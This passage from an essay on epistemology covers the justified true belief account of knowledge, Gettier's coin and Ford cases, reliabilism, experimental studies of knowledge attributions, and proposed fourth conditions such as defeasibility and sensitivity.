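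Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, support the weak sense with an argument about ignorance. They say that a person either knows a truth or is ignorant of it. But it would be wrong to call someone ignorant of a fact she believes, even if she believes it for a bad reason. So there must be a sense in which she knows it. Unlike Sartwell, they accept that "know" also has a stronger sense, the one epistemologists have tried to define.

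Someone who holds that "know" has only one sense can deny that everyone is either knowledgeable or ignorant about a given fact. A person who has the right answer by luck may be neither, and we can say "She didn't know, but she guessed right" without calling her ignorant.

The Vienna example is also less clear than it looks. Le Morvan (2005), in *Goldman on Knowledge as True Belief*, discusses a classroom version in which a pupil, Billy, confidently answers "Vienna". The teacher will probably say that he knows, but she may be assuming that he has some reason for his answer, as confident people normally do. Le Morvan then supposes that she asks for the capitals of France, Japan, Nigeria and New Zealand, and Billy answers "Vienna" each time because he thinks it is the capital of every country. His belief about Austria is still true, so if "know" had an ordinary weak sense, the teacher should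 still be able to say that he knows it, but she would hardly do so.

The party example needs a different reply, because the friend may only want to know whether the surprise is spoiled, whatever Eugene's reasons are. Many philosophers would say that the answer "yes" is then good enough for her purposes, though not strictly true. Aikin illustrates this with Carl, who bets his house on the number three because he loves the number, and wins. The casino manager may let Carl say he knew it would come up, since correcting him would make no practical difference, but Carl's wife will want to know what reason he had to believe it.

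Hawthorne himself treated a second sense as only one of several possible explanations, and he had good reason to be cautious. If every relaxed use of a word revealed a new sense, "everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" would show that "know" has a sense that doesn't require truth either. Goldman and Olsson would need to explain why the remark about Eugene is literal and the one about ulcers is not. Even if they could, the JTB account would survive, because its defenders could say that it defines the stronger sense.

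### How people judge unjustified beliefs

Sackris and Beebe also tested cases in which the person clearly has a belief. They gave 189 students stories about people who come to believe a truth through a delusion or a dream. In one, a delusional student believes that 125 is the square root of 15,625 because demons told him so. Of the answers, 54.5% leaned towards saying the character knew, and about a third leaned the other way. In another study, a father believes his daughter is innocent of murder despite compelling evidence against her, and the real murderer later confesses. People rated "knew all along" at an average of 4.43 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. A separate group, asked how likely her innocence was given the information he had, gave an average of 3.62.

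Nolte, Rose and Turri noticed in *Experimental Evidence that Knowledge Entails Justification* that nobody had asked these participants whether the beliefs were justified. They asked about both knowledge and justification in five stories, including a similar one about a father called Andy. On a six-point scale, people rated Andy's belief as more clearly justified (4.77) than known (4.08), but they may have meant that a father is right to stand by his daughter. When Nolte and colleagues asked whether *the evidence* justified his belief, the justification rating fell to 2.77, while the knowledge rating was 4.60.

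If people meant what they said, that is a case of knowledge without supporting evidence. Nolte and colleagues suspected that participants were taking Andy's point of view, so they asked 105 other people whether Andy "only thinks he knows" or "actually does know". Only 25% chose "actually does know". A final experiment used this kind of choice for both knowledge and justification. Across all five stories, people attributed justification more often (47%) than knowledge (32%).

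Nolte and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of knowledge requires justification. Their results give good reason to doubt that people literally think Andy knows. The results are less helpful on whether knowledge requires *evidence*, because the final experiment again used the broader word "justified".

However, in a more recent experiment, summarised on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, 1,295 Americans judged whether someone knew various claims about climate change and astrophysics. Strength of belief had the largest effect on their judgements, and justification contributed little. But participants didn't treat truth as necessary either, so a philosopher who rejects the justification condition on this evidence would also have to reconsider the truth condition.

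### Reliability without reasons

William and Plato's jurors lack good reasons, but they also formed their beliefs in unreliable ways. A confident belief about a coin toss that has no basis is as likely to be wrong as right, and eloquence can support either side of a case. Reliabilists think this unreliability is the real defect. On the simple version in Olsson's *Reliabilism as Explicating Knowledge* (2012), a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and a reliable process produced or sustains her belief.

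This view is attractive partly because it applies easily to animals and infants. A dog seems to know where its bowl is, though it is hard to say whether it has reasons for thinking so. Barnett suggests that the dog may have knowledge only in the weak sense of true belief. A reliabilist can say that the dog knows in the same sense as its owner, because its eyes and memory work well.

Two imaginary cases are meant to show that reliability is not enough, and Olsson's *Reliabilism* lists both among the standard objections to the theory. Laurence BonJour's case, from 1980, concerns a man called Norman who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it. BonJour argued that Norman is irrational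 to hold it, because from his own point of view its truth is an accident. He has no more reason to trust it than to trust a hunch.

Keith Lehrer's 1990 case replaces the psychic power with a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer held that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea that the information is correct.

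Some reliabilists accept that both men know, and blame our reluctance to say so on the strangeness of the stories. Alvin Goldman instead proposed an extra requirement in 1986. He argued that Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have found some sign of it by now, and that his failure to reason this way undermines his belief. This gives the verdict BonJour wanted, but Goldman also concedes something to him, because whether Norman is justified now depends partly on how he should reason from what he already knows, not only on the reliability of his clairvoyance.

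The opposite demand, that a person must have reason to think her source is reliable, seems too strong. A small child who sees a cup on the table knows it is there, though she has never considered whether her eyes are reliable. Internalists can reply that the child does have a reason, since the cup looks to her as if it is there, while Norman has only a bare conviction. The two cases do differ in this way, but internalists still have to explain why an experience counts as a reason and a conviction does not.

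The JTB account can accommodate reliabilism if, as Goldman thought, a reliable process is what makes a belief justified. Other philosophers deny that knowledge requires justification. Le Morvan names Fred Dretske, William Alston and Alvin Plantinga among them, and observes that each adds some other condition to true belief. If they are right, knowledge does require a third condition, contrary to Sartwell, but the JTB account is wrong about what that condition is.

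### Whether a justified belief can be false

Most philosophers on both sides of this dispute think that a justified belief can be false. Barnett gives the example of the Newtonian physics he learned at school. He had trustworthy teachers and textbooks and no reason to suspect that they were simplifying, so his belief was justified, though he now regards it as false. He also argues that good reasons need not be perfect, because people are always liable to error and would otherwise have almost no justified beliefs.

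Internalists have a further reason to hold that justification depends only on what a person can become aware of. Two people could have exactly the same experiences all their lives, even if a demon produced one person's experiences to deceive her. If both believe that there is a tree outside, internalism implies that they are equally justified, though the deceived person is wrong.

Allowing justification to be fallible leaves open how strong it must be. Kelp describes a lottery in which a ticket has a one in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot. Before the draw, someone who believes that a particular ticket will lose has excellent grounds and is almost certainly right. Yet most people would say that she doesn't know it will lose. A newspaper that prints the winning numbers is surely wrong more often than once in fourteen million times, but a reader can learn from it that the ticket lost.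 So the justification condition must require more than a high probability. A fallibilist might add that the newspaper's report depends on the result of the draw, while the odds are the same whichever ticket wins.

An infallibilist, who holds that justification must guarantee truth, can say more simply that the ticket holder doesn't know because even enormous odds leave a chance of winning. Infallibilism would also make the truth condition redundant. It would rule out Gettier's two cases, because the man in each reasons from a justified belief that is false. And as Hofmann points out, Sartwell could no longer complain that truth and justification are separate goals, because anyone with this kind of justification would also have the truth.

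It is hard to say who has justification of this kind. If the believer must be able to recognise the guarantee, the result is the same scepticism that Classical Infallibilism led to. An infallibilist can avoid this by allowing the guarantee to depend on facts that the believer can't check. A traveller who sees a lake would then be justified in believing that there is water ahead, because she could not be *seeing* the lake unless it was there. An equally careful traveller who sees a mirage that looks exactly the same would not be justified. Infallibilists can say that this second traveller has an excellent excuse, but many philosophers would say that her belief is justified and she was simply unlucky.

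## Gettier's two counterexamples, step by step

Gettier assumes that a justified belief can be false, which infallibilists deny. He also assumes a principle that philosophers call the closure of justification. Suppose a person is justified in believing P, and P entails Q, which means that Q must be true if P is. If she deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then she is justified in believing Q as well.

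Together, these assumptions allow a justified belief to be true by luck. A valid deduction can lead from a falsehood to a truth. Someone who thinks that Toronto is the capital of Canada can deduce that the capital is in Ontario, and she will be right, because the actual capital, Ottawa, is also in Ontario. If she read that Toronto is the capital in a normally trustworthy atlas, she may be justified in believing it. If she is, then by closure she is also justified in believing that the capital is in Ontario.

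### The ten coins

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will be chosen, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* calls this last detail "odd but imaginable". Smith now has strong evidence for a claim with two parts, which Gettier labelled (d):

(d) Jones will get the job, and Jones has ten coins in his pocket.

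Smith sees that (d) entails a further claim, and he accepts it for that reason:

(e) The man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

The president's assurance is wrong. Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of either fact.

So (d) is false, but (e) is true, because Smith is the man who will get the job and he has ten coins. Smith believes (e) because he inferred it from (d), and he is justified because he had strong evidence for (d) and reasoned correctly. He meets all three conditions, so the JTB account implies that he knows (e).

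Gettier thought it equally clear that Smith does not know (e). The number of coins in Smith's own pocket makes (e) true, and Smith does not know that number. He based his belief on the coins of a man who will not get the job. If Smith had been carrying nine coins, he would have believed (e) just as firmly, on the same evidence, and been wrong.

### The Ford and Barcelona

Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned a car for as long as Smith can remember, always a Ford, and has just offered Smith a lift in one. Smith also has a friend, Brown, and has no idea where he is. Smith picks three place names at random, Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk, and forms a belief with each. One is that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Boston, and the other two are the same except that they put Brown in Barcelona and in Brest-Litovsk.

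An "either ... or" claim of this kind is true if at least one of its parts is true. All three claims therefore follow from the claim that Jones owns a Ford. Smith sees this and accepts them.

In fact Jones doesn't currently own a Ford, and the car he is driving is rented. By coincidence, Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief about Barcelona is therefore true, and by closure it is justified, but he doesn't seem to know it. Gettier didn't explain this verdict separately, but his explanation of the coin case applies here too. The belief is true because of where Brown is, and Smith has no information about where Brown is. Smith has the same grounds for his other two beliefs, and both are false, which makes it easy to see that he was right about Barcelona by luck.

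Few people would form such beliefs, but the example doesn't depend on their strangeness. Malmgren (2011), in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*, uses a more natural version. Smith concludes from what he has seen of Jones that someone in his office owns a Ford. Jones no longer has one, but Brown, who also works there, does. Malmgren has a thief take Jones's car, but it is safer to suppose that Jones sold it, because the victim of a theft still owns the car.

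### What the cases prove

Gettier claimed only that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. *The Inclusion Problem in Epistemology* (Blog of the APA, 2016) states the claim he attacked as the conditional that if someone has a justified true belief that P, then she knows that P. Neither of his cases tests whether truth, belief and justification are each necessary. That would take a case such as Radford's quiz, in which someone seems to know although a condition is missing. Gettier also did not suggest a replacement for the account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

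The stories need only small changes to work against Ayer's and Chisholm's versions. Ayer's version requires Smith to be sure of his conclusion and to have the right to be sure, and both stories allow this.

But at least one account available in 1963 avoided the objection. Verhaegh reports that A. D. Woozley's *Theory of Knowledge* (1949) required a person to have a true belief supported by evidence, and to be right about both the evidence and how it bore on the proposition. If part of Smith's evidence for his Barcelona belief is that Jones owns a Ford, then Smith is wrong about his evidence, and Woozley's account correctly implies that he doesn't know.

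### The argument in logical form

Since the JTB account is meant to hold in every possible situation, a critic has to show only that justified true belief without knowledge is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* begins with the most obvious way of doing so:

1. Someone could stand to a proposition as Smith does in Gettier's story.
2. Necessarily, anyone who stands to a proposition in that way has a justified true belief in it but does not know it.
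3. So someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge.

In symbols, Gsp means that person s stands to proposition p as Smith does in the story, Jsp that s has a justified true belief that p, and Ksp that s knows that p. The diamond means "possibly", the box "necessarily", ∃ "there is", ∀ "for every" and ¬ "not":

1. ◊∃s∃p Gsp
2. □∀s∀p (Gsp → (Jsp ∧ ¬Ksp))
3. ◊∃s∃p (Jsp ∧ ¬Ksp)

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the British philosopher Timothy Williamson pointed out that premise 2 is false. Gettier's stories are only a few sentences long and leave out almost everything about Smith, including whether he has other evidence. Malmgren notes that in her office version, Smith might have good reason to think that he often hallucinates people driving Fords and misremembers what cars they used to own, so his belief would be unjustified. Or a trustworthy colleague might have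 told him separately that someone in the office owns a Ford, and then he would know it. Both possibilities are consistent with the story, but neither is a case of justified true belief without knowledge.

Williamson's repair was to replace premise 2 with a counterfactual, a claim about what would be so if something else were:

If someone were related to a proposition as Smith is in the story, he would have a justified true belief in it but would not know it.

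A counterfactual can be true even if there are possible exceptions to it. If there was no mattress nearby, "If I had dropped that glass, it would have broken" may be true even though a glass dropped onto a mattress could survive. Likewise, people in Smith's position don't normally have reason to think that they hallucinate Fords, so 2* isn't made false by the possibility that one of them does. Premises 1 and 2* still support the conclusion, since the story could happen and, if it did, someone would have a justified true belief without knowledge.

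Williamson (2005), in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, argued that judging imaginary cases such as Gettier's takes only the general ability to think about what would happen if things were different. Many had thought it takes a special kind of rational intuition. He also presented a real Gettier case to show how little difference it makes whether the case is imaginary.

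Malmgren objects that 2* depends too much on what the world happens to be like. Suppose you discovered that your uncle, who is also called Smith, fits the office story in every detail but has good reason to think he hallucinates Fords. No possible case is closer than an actual one, so 2* would be false. Yet nobody who learned about the uncle would take back the judgement that the Smith in the story has a justified true belief without knowledge. They would say that the story was not meant to be about someone like him. Geddes, in *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, defends a view related to Williamson's by asking what the situation described would *normally* be enough for. The uncle's situation is not normal, so it is not a counterexample to this view.

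Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis suggested instead that philosophers read Gettier's text as they would read any other fiction. Readers of a novel assume that the characters have blood in their veins, even if the novelist never mentions it. Similarly, readers of Gettier assume that Smith has no stray evidence about Fords or coins, and they judge the situation with those unstated details included. Williamson replied that what is true in a fiction may depend on what the real world is like, so the problem of the uncle could return.

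Malmgren's own solution is the simplest. She thinks the judgement is only that someone *could* be in Smith's position and have a justified true belief without knowledge. This entails the conclusion without any other premise, and it allows for versions of the case in which Smith is unjustified or does know. One might object that this judgement comes close to just denying the JTB account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the account never had much intuitive support of its own. Philosophers accepted it because it seemed to fit their judgements about particular cases better than its rivals did, so a judgement about a new case can count against it.

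This dispute is about what philosophers are judging when they judge Gettier's cases, and it does little to help the JTB account. A critic needs only one way of filling in the story's details so that Smith's true belief is justified but he doesn't know. If a reader worries about hallucinations or helpful colleagues, the critic can add a sentence to rule them out.

### Attempts to block the counterexamples

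Gettier's counterexamples still work if Smith has stronger evidence. A defender of the account might say that Smith was too trusting, since the president's assurance wasn't binding and Jones could have been driving a Ford he didn't own. But Smith could have read Jones's signed letter of appointment, which the company later withdrew, or examined the car's papers an hour before Jones sold it. A critic can adapt the story to any standard of justification that a false belief could meet. Only infallible justification avoids this, and it brings back the infallibilist's difficulties. If Jones had still owned the Ford, most people would say that Smith knew he did, on the same evidence that the defender calls inadequate. The defender must either deny that Smith would have known this or say that the same evidence would have justified his belief if Jones had kept the car.

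Another reply is that Smith is justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford but not in believing what he deduces from it. Some philosophers do reject closure. In Fred Dretske's best-known example, a zoo visitor sees what look like zebras. If the animals are zebras, they are not mules painted with stripes. But the visitor has not checked for painted mules, so it is doubtful whether her evidence justifies ruling them out.

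Smith, by contrast, merely moves from a claim to a weaker one, like someone who reasons that since Anna is in the kitchen, somebody is. He doesn't use his evidence about Jones to rule out an unusual way in which that evidence could be misleading. If a step like Smith's could lead from a justified belief to an unjustified one, people could hardly rely on reasoning at all. Gettier's principle is also fairly modest. It covers only people who make the deduction and accept the conclusion because of it, so it doesn't imply that anyone is justified in believing every distant consequence of her beliefs.

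Philosophers have since found examples that don't need closure. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James is sitting in a park and sees what looks like a dog in a nearby field. It is actually a robot that nobody could tell from a real dog by looking, and he has never heard of such robots. There is a real dog a few feet away from it, out of his sight. His belief that there is a dog in the field is therefore true, and it seems as well justified as most beliefs based on sight. Arguably, he didn't deduce it from any other belief. So giving up closure might deal with Gettier's cases about Smith, but it wouldn't save the justified true belief account.

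The wording of the ten-coins case raises a different objection. People sometimes use a description to refer to a particular person even if it doesn't fit him. A guest who says "the man drinking champagne is a judge" may be talking about someone whose glass contains only sparkling water. Perhaps Smith likewise uses "the man who will get the job" to refer to Jones. His belief would then be that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith knows this, since it is true and he counted the coins, so the case would no longer be a counterexample.

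But Smith accepted (e) because he saw that it followed from (d), and the claim that follows is about whoever gets the job. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes him as believing that "whoever will get the job" has ten coins. Smith could also hold a belief about Jones's coins, but that would be an additional belief. The objection also doesn't apply to Gettier's other case, since "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona" contains no description that could refer to the wrong man. The same is true of "someone in the office owns a Ford".

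Someone could give any of these replies and still agree that Smith lacks knowledge. A few philosophers dispute that he lacks knowledge, and defending their view takes more than adjusting the details of the story.

### Mirages, runners and stopped clocks

In about 770, long before Gettier, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described true beliefs that fall short of knowledge in this way. He imagined people looking for water on a hot day. They think they see some, but it is a mirage. When they reach the spot, they find water under a rock. Dharmottara denied that they had known about the water, because they "were just lucky". He also described an observer who sees a dark cloud in the distance, takes it for smoke and concludes that there is a fire. The cloud is actually a swarm of insects attracted by the smell of roasting meat. There is a fire under the meat, but it hasn't begun to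 smoke.

Peter of Mantua, a fourteenth-century Italian philosopher, gave an example about two runners. You see Plato running beside you but mistake him for Socrates, so you firmly believe that Socrates is running. Socrates is also running, but in Rome. Bertrand Russell's example, from *Human Knowledge* (1948), is a stopped clock. Someone who looks at it when it happens to show the right time forms a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is. *Knowing What Knowing Is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018), by the philosopher Stephen Hetherington, retells the story with a clock that reads 9:12.

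All of these can serve as counterexamples to the JTB account, though some need an added assumption. Russell says only that the person *believes* the clock is going. For her belief about the time to be justified, she must also have good reason to trust the clock, perhaps because it has kept time for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge* points out that Russell was discussing the nature of belief and paid no special attention to justification. He returned to the clock in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), where he called it the "stock example" of a true belief that isn't knowledge. He was using it to show that true belief is not enough for knowledge, which a lucky guess would have shown equally well.

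The medieval examples had a similar target. According to Hilpinen's *Sed ubi Socrates currit?* (2017), they were objections to the common view that knowledge is firmly held true belief. In response, some of the philosophers who discussed them proposed further conditions on knowledge. Some of these conditions concerned how a person had acquired the belief, and others concerned what she might learn later and whether she could answer objections.

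Dharmottara and his predecessor Dharmakirti were asking what makes an episode of awareness reliable, and part of Dharmottara's answer was that it leads a person to obtain the thing it presents. The travellers do obtain water, so the mirage example seems designed to test whether this kind of success is enough. Only philosophers who didn't read Sanskrit or Tibetan neglected such examples. Later Indian philosophers continued to discuss them for centuries, including Śrīharṣa in the twelfth century and Gaṅgeśa in the fourteenth.

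Gettier, by contrast, attacked a definition his readers had recently seen in print. He quoted it from two well-known philosophers, numbered its conditions and showed that Smith met each of them. Readers who wanted to keep the definition could see exactly which steps they could dispute. He also had an unusually large audience for the subject. Verhaegh counts 174 articles with "know", "knowing" or "knowledge" in the title in English-language philosophy journals between 1945 and 1962.

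That audience had also come to accept his method. Norman Malcolm had argued in 1942 that philosophers should consider how people *would* use an expression in situations that may never arise. By the early 1950s, Malcolm was testing conditions for knowledge against invented stories, such as the one about the gorge. So Gettier could expect his readers to accept two stories about Smith as evidence against a definition.

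Russell's clock is the hardest case to explain, because he published it in English only fifteen years before Gettier's paper. He also knew the kind of definition it counts against, since he called an analysis of the JTB form "traditional" that same year, 1948. But he thought that "knowledge" was "a term incapable of precision", and a counterexample to one exact definition of knowledge would not surprise someone who expects them all to fail.

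## How Gettier cases are made, and why a fourth condition has not stopped them

In both of Gettier's cases, Smith has bad luck and then good luck. Strong evidence misleads him about Jones, and then something he has no information about makes his conclusion true anyway. In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994), the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski turned this pattern into a recipe for counterexamples, which she argued works against almost every definition of knowledge as true belief plus something else. If she is right, the recipe defeats the most popular response to Gettier, which is to keep the JTB account and add a fourth condition that Smith fails to meet.

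### The double-luck recipe

A Gettier case starts with a belief that is justified well enough for knowledge. Bad luck would then make the belief false, although the believer has done nothing unusual. But good luck unrelated to her justification makes it true, so she is still justified but right only by chance.

Zagzebski's best-known example was aimed at Plantinga, who had replaced justification with what he called warrant. On his theory, a belief has warrant when the believer's faculties are working properly, in a suitable environment, according to a design plan that aims at truth. In the example, Mary has often recognised her husband in his usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light. One evening she sees a man in the chair and believes that her husband is in the living room. The man is her husband's brother, who looks very like him and who she has strong reason to think is in Australia.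 Her eyes are working as well as usual and nobody is trying to fool her, so her belief has warrant, but it is false. Now suppose her husband is also in the room, sitting where she can't see him. Her belief is then true and has as much warrant as before, but she doesn't know that he is there.

Plantinga could say that Mary was a little hasty, but she was no hastier than on all the evenings when she was right. If that much haste rules out warrant, people know far less than Plantinga thought.

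The general argument is short. Let X be any condition that someone adds to the JTB account.

1. Suppose that justification and X together do not guarantee truth. Then someone could have a false belief that is justified and meets X.
2. Change her situation so that luck makes the belief true, without affecting her justification or X.
3. She now has a justified true belief that meets X, but she is right by luck and so doesn't know.
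4. So justified true belief plus X is not sufficient for knowledge.

Step 2 assumes that the good luck can always be added without affecting X. In *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy*, Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit (2003) propose a condition for which this is false: a belief has what knowledge requires only if it *would not* be accidentally true if it were true. A belief is accidentally true when what makes it true has no proper relation to the person's reasons or to the processes that produced the belief. Suppose a zookeeper accidentally poisons the zoo's only zebra and paints a mule to replace it. Visitors look at the mule and believe that there is a zebra in the enclosure. Their belief is false, but if it had been true, that would have been because the zebra had survived or the keeper had found another, and they would have been looking at it. So their false belief meets the condition.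 If we follow the recipe and hide a live zebra behind the mule, the belief becomes accidentally true and no longer meets the condition.

Zagzebski's argument therefore doesn't cover every possible X. But the condition depends on the phrase "proper relation", and most of the work of solving Gettier's problem is explaining when a truth is properly related to someone's reasons.

The two main options for someone who accepts Zagzebski's argument are to choose conditions that no false belief can meet or to stop trying to analyse knowledge. Zagzebski also mentions a more relaxed attitude to luck, on which Gettier cases count as knowledge, but that would make a fourth condition unnecessary.

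Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, choose conditions that guarantee truth. They distinguish reasons that merely support a belief from reasons that are also adequate. Their logic includes the axiom

r:φ → (r → φ),

which means that if r is a reason to believe φ, and r is adequate, then φ is true. Smith's reasons support his belief about the coins, but they are not adequate. If justification requires adequate reasons, his belief is unjustified and the JTB account gives the right verdict. Egré and colleagues leave "adequate" undefined, however, and they admit that a definition might have to mention knowledge.

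Many others also built a guarantee of truth into their conditions because of Gettier. Howard-Snyder and colleagues list theorists of very different kinds who did this, including Plantinga, who later added a clause for the purpose. Zagzebski's recipe doesn't work against such conditions, so their critics have had to find other counterexamples.

### False premises

The simplest correction to the JTB account is to require that the person did not infer the belief from anything false. Michael Clark proposed a version in 1963, soon after Gettier's paper appeared. It rules out knowledge in both of Gettier's cases, because Smith reasons from the false claims that Jones will get the job and that Jones owns a Ford.

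The robot dog case is a counterexample to the requirement that a belief not rest on a false premise, because James arguably doesn't infer his belief from anything. Zagzebski's recipe applies here because a belief can meet this requirement and still be false.

A defender can extend the condition to cover false assumptions, such as James's assumption that the thing he is looking at is a dog. But Turri objects in *Manifest Failure* that the condition then rules out too much. In his example, Hans brings 100 copies of a handout to a talk, counts 53 people and concludes that he has enough. There are only 52, because one man changed seats and Hans counted him twice. Hans surely knows that he has enough copies, even though he inferred it from a wrong count.

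The defender might answer that Hans could have relied on the true belief that *about* fifty people were there. But Smith also has true beliefs that support his conclusion, including that the president told him Jones would get the job. The defender would have to explain why having such a belief allows Hans to know his conclusion but does not allow Smith to know his.

### Causes and fake barns

In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that a person knows something only if the fact she believes is causally connected to her belief in an appropriate way. Brown's being in Barcelona did not help cause Smith's belief, and the real dog did not help cause James's. The simplest version of the theory drops justification and requires only that the fact cause the belief, so it has no more conditions than the JTB account.

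The difficulty lies in the word "appropriate". Turri's *In Gettier's wake* describes a man called Shep who sees a dog disguised as a sheep across a field. He concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and there is, hidden behind the dog. If a farmer disguised the dog because there was a sheep in the field, then the sheep's presence caused Shep's belief, but in such a roundabout way that he still doesn't know. Mathematics is also a problem, because it is unclear how the fact that two plus two is four could cause anything. So is the future, since tomorrow's events can't cause today's beliefs.

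Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, gave up the causal requirement and described a famous case that it can't handle. He later credited the example to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming a cow, a tractor, a silo and a barn as they pass. He has excellent eyesight, a full view of the barn and little traffic to distract him. Most people would say he knows that it is a barn. But the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and travellers always mistake them for barns. Henry hasn't come across one yet, and the barn he is looking at is real. If a facade had stood there instead, he would have taken it for a barn too. Goldman thought that anyone who learned this would be strongly inclined to say that Henry doesn't know it is a barn.

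Henry's evidence is the same whether or not there are facades nearby, so the facades should make no difference on the JTB account. They make no difference on the causal theory either, because a real barn causes his belief in the ordinary way. He also does not rely on a false premise.

Goldman proposed that a person knows that P only if she can distinguish the actual situation from any relevant possible situation in which P is false. The facades make it a relevant possibility that Henry is looking at one, and he can't tell a facade from a barn. If the only facades were in Sweden, the possibility might not be relevant. This explains the verdict, but the account needs a rule for which possibilities are relevant, and Goldman did not supply one. He was inclined to think that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle the matter, which depends partly on what the speaker has in mind. Someone who has just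 come from a class on Descartes's demon may take seriously a possibility she would otherwise ignore.

Philosophers disagree about whether Henry knows. Zagzebski treats his case as another example of double luck, because he is unlucky to be in a place where he can't reliably recognize barns by sight, and lucky to be looking at a real one. But unlike Mary, Henry sees the thing that makes his belief true, and nothing goes wrong between the barn and his belief. William Lycan holds that Henry knows, and Ernest Sosa has defended a theory that implies he does. Experimenters have also put such cases to people outside philosophy.

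Turri, in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, also argues that Henry knows, using the case of a hooligan who drives into the district and destroys the one real barn with a bazooka. The hooligan seems to have known he was destroying a barn, so he must have known it was a barn. He had the same evidence as Henry, so Henry knew too. But Turri makes a parallel argument about a cruel Mary, who sees the brother in the chair and presses a button that gives her husband electric shocks whenever he is at home. If the hooligan's case shows that Henry knows, hers should show that the original Mary knows, which Turri's own theory denies. He also concedes that people may say the villains "knew" because they want to blame them. A better reason to think Henry knows is that he actually sees the barn. If he does know, the facade case is not a counterexample to the JTB account, but the Mary and Smith cases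 still are.

### Defeating truths

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson in 1969, and Peter Klein in 1971, proposed another fourth condition, which concerns truths the person is unaware of. Suppose evidence E justifies her in believing P. A truth F defeats this justification if E and F together would not justify her in believing P. They proposed that knowledge is justified true belief with a justification that no truth defeats.

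This condition gives the standard verdict on every Gettier case discussed so far. The fact that Jones doesn't own a Ford defeats Smith's justification, and the fact that the man in the chair is the brother defeats Mary's. If Henry doesn't know, the condition can explain that too, because the fact that the district is full of facades defeats his justification.

But the condition also rules out ordinary knowledge. In an example from Turri, you have just got tenure and you phone your friend Sophia to tell her. Neither of you knows that your dean has gone insane and is certain you didn't get it. Your word, combined with the fact that the dean is certain of the opposite, doesn't justify Sophia in believing you. But surely she knows you got tenure, since you told her and the dean is insane. Gilbert Harman had already argued that some misleading truth of this kind almost always exists, in which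 case the condition would mean that people know almost nothing.

Defenders of the theory therefore allow a defeating truth F as long as a further truth, F*, cancels it, so that E, F and F* together justify belief in P. For example, the dean's insanity cancels the dean's certainty. Turri objects that the modified theory counts Gettier cases as knowledge. Dr Lamb has excellent evidence that her student Linus owns a Lamborghini, and she concludes that at least one of her students owns one. Linus has only borrowed the car, but a quiet student in the back row does own one. The fact about Linus defeats her justification. But her evidence, the fact about Linus and the fact about the quiet student together justify her conclusion, because the last entails it. The modified theory therefore implies that she knows it. The same holds for any Gettier case, since P is itself true and can serve as F*.

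*Defeasibility and gettierization* calls this the hardest objection to the theory but argues that it fails. One possible reply is that F* must restore the original justification, not provide a new one. Once Sophia learns that the dean is insane, she can go back to relying on your word, whereas the quiet student's car gives Dr Lamb a reason that has nothing to do with Linus. The difference seems real, but a theory that relies on it also needs a criterion for when a justification is the original one.

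Zagzebski argues that the unrestricted condition guarantees truth and so makes the truth condition redundant, because if P is false, its falsity is itself a truth that defeats any evidence for P. If the theory's defenders weaken the condition enough for some false beliefs to pass, her recipe for Gettier cases applies again.

She illustrates this with a doctor whose patient has all the symptoms of virus X and a very high level of antibodies against it. The doctor concludes that he has virus X. No other known virus causes these symptoms, and no evidence within her reach counts significantly against the diagnosis. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, because the patient has an unusual biochemistry. He has also caught virus X again, but too recently for it to affect his symptoms or antibodies. The diagnosis is therefore true, and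 the doctor has made no mistake, but she doesn't know that he has the virus. The unrestricted condition excludes this case because the truth about the unknown virus defeats her evidence, but a condition limited to evidence within her reach doesn't exclude it.

This correction adds more to the JTB account than any other. Under it, whether someone knows what time it is depends on every truth and on the rules for which truths cancel others.

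### Luck, sensitivity and safety

Since luck seems to be the problem, the fourth condition could forbid it. In 1968 Peter Unger proposed that a person knows that P if and only if it is not at all accidental that she is right about P. This leaves open which accidents matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and learns a great deal from it. She is lucky to have these true beliefs, but she still has knowledge. Restricting the condition to luck that is incompatible with knowledge would explain very little.

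In 1981 Robert Nozick offered a more exact condition, called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not believe P if P were false. Dharmottara's travellers fail this test. If there had been no water under the rock, they would still have seen the mirage and believed that there was water.

Saul Kripke showed that sensitivity gives strange results in Henry's district. Suppose that all the real barns are red and all the facades are green, though Henry does not know this. He looks at the real barn and believes that there is a red barn in front of him. This belief is sensitive, because if it were false he would be looking at a green facade and would not believe it. His belief that there is a barn in front of him is not sensitive, since a green facade would have fooled him. On a theory that relies on sensitivity, he could therefore know that there is a red barn there but not that there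 is a barn.

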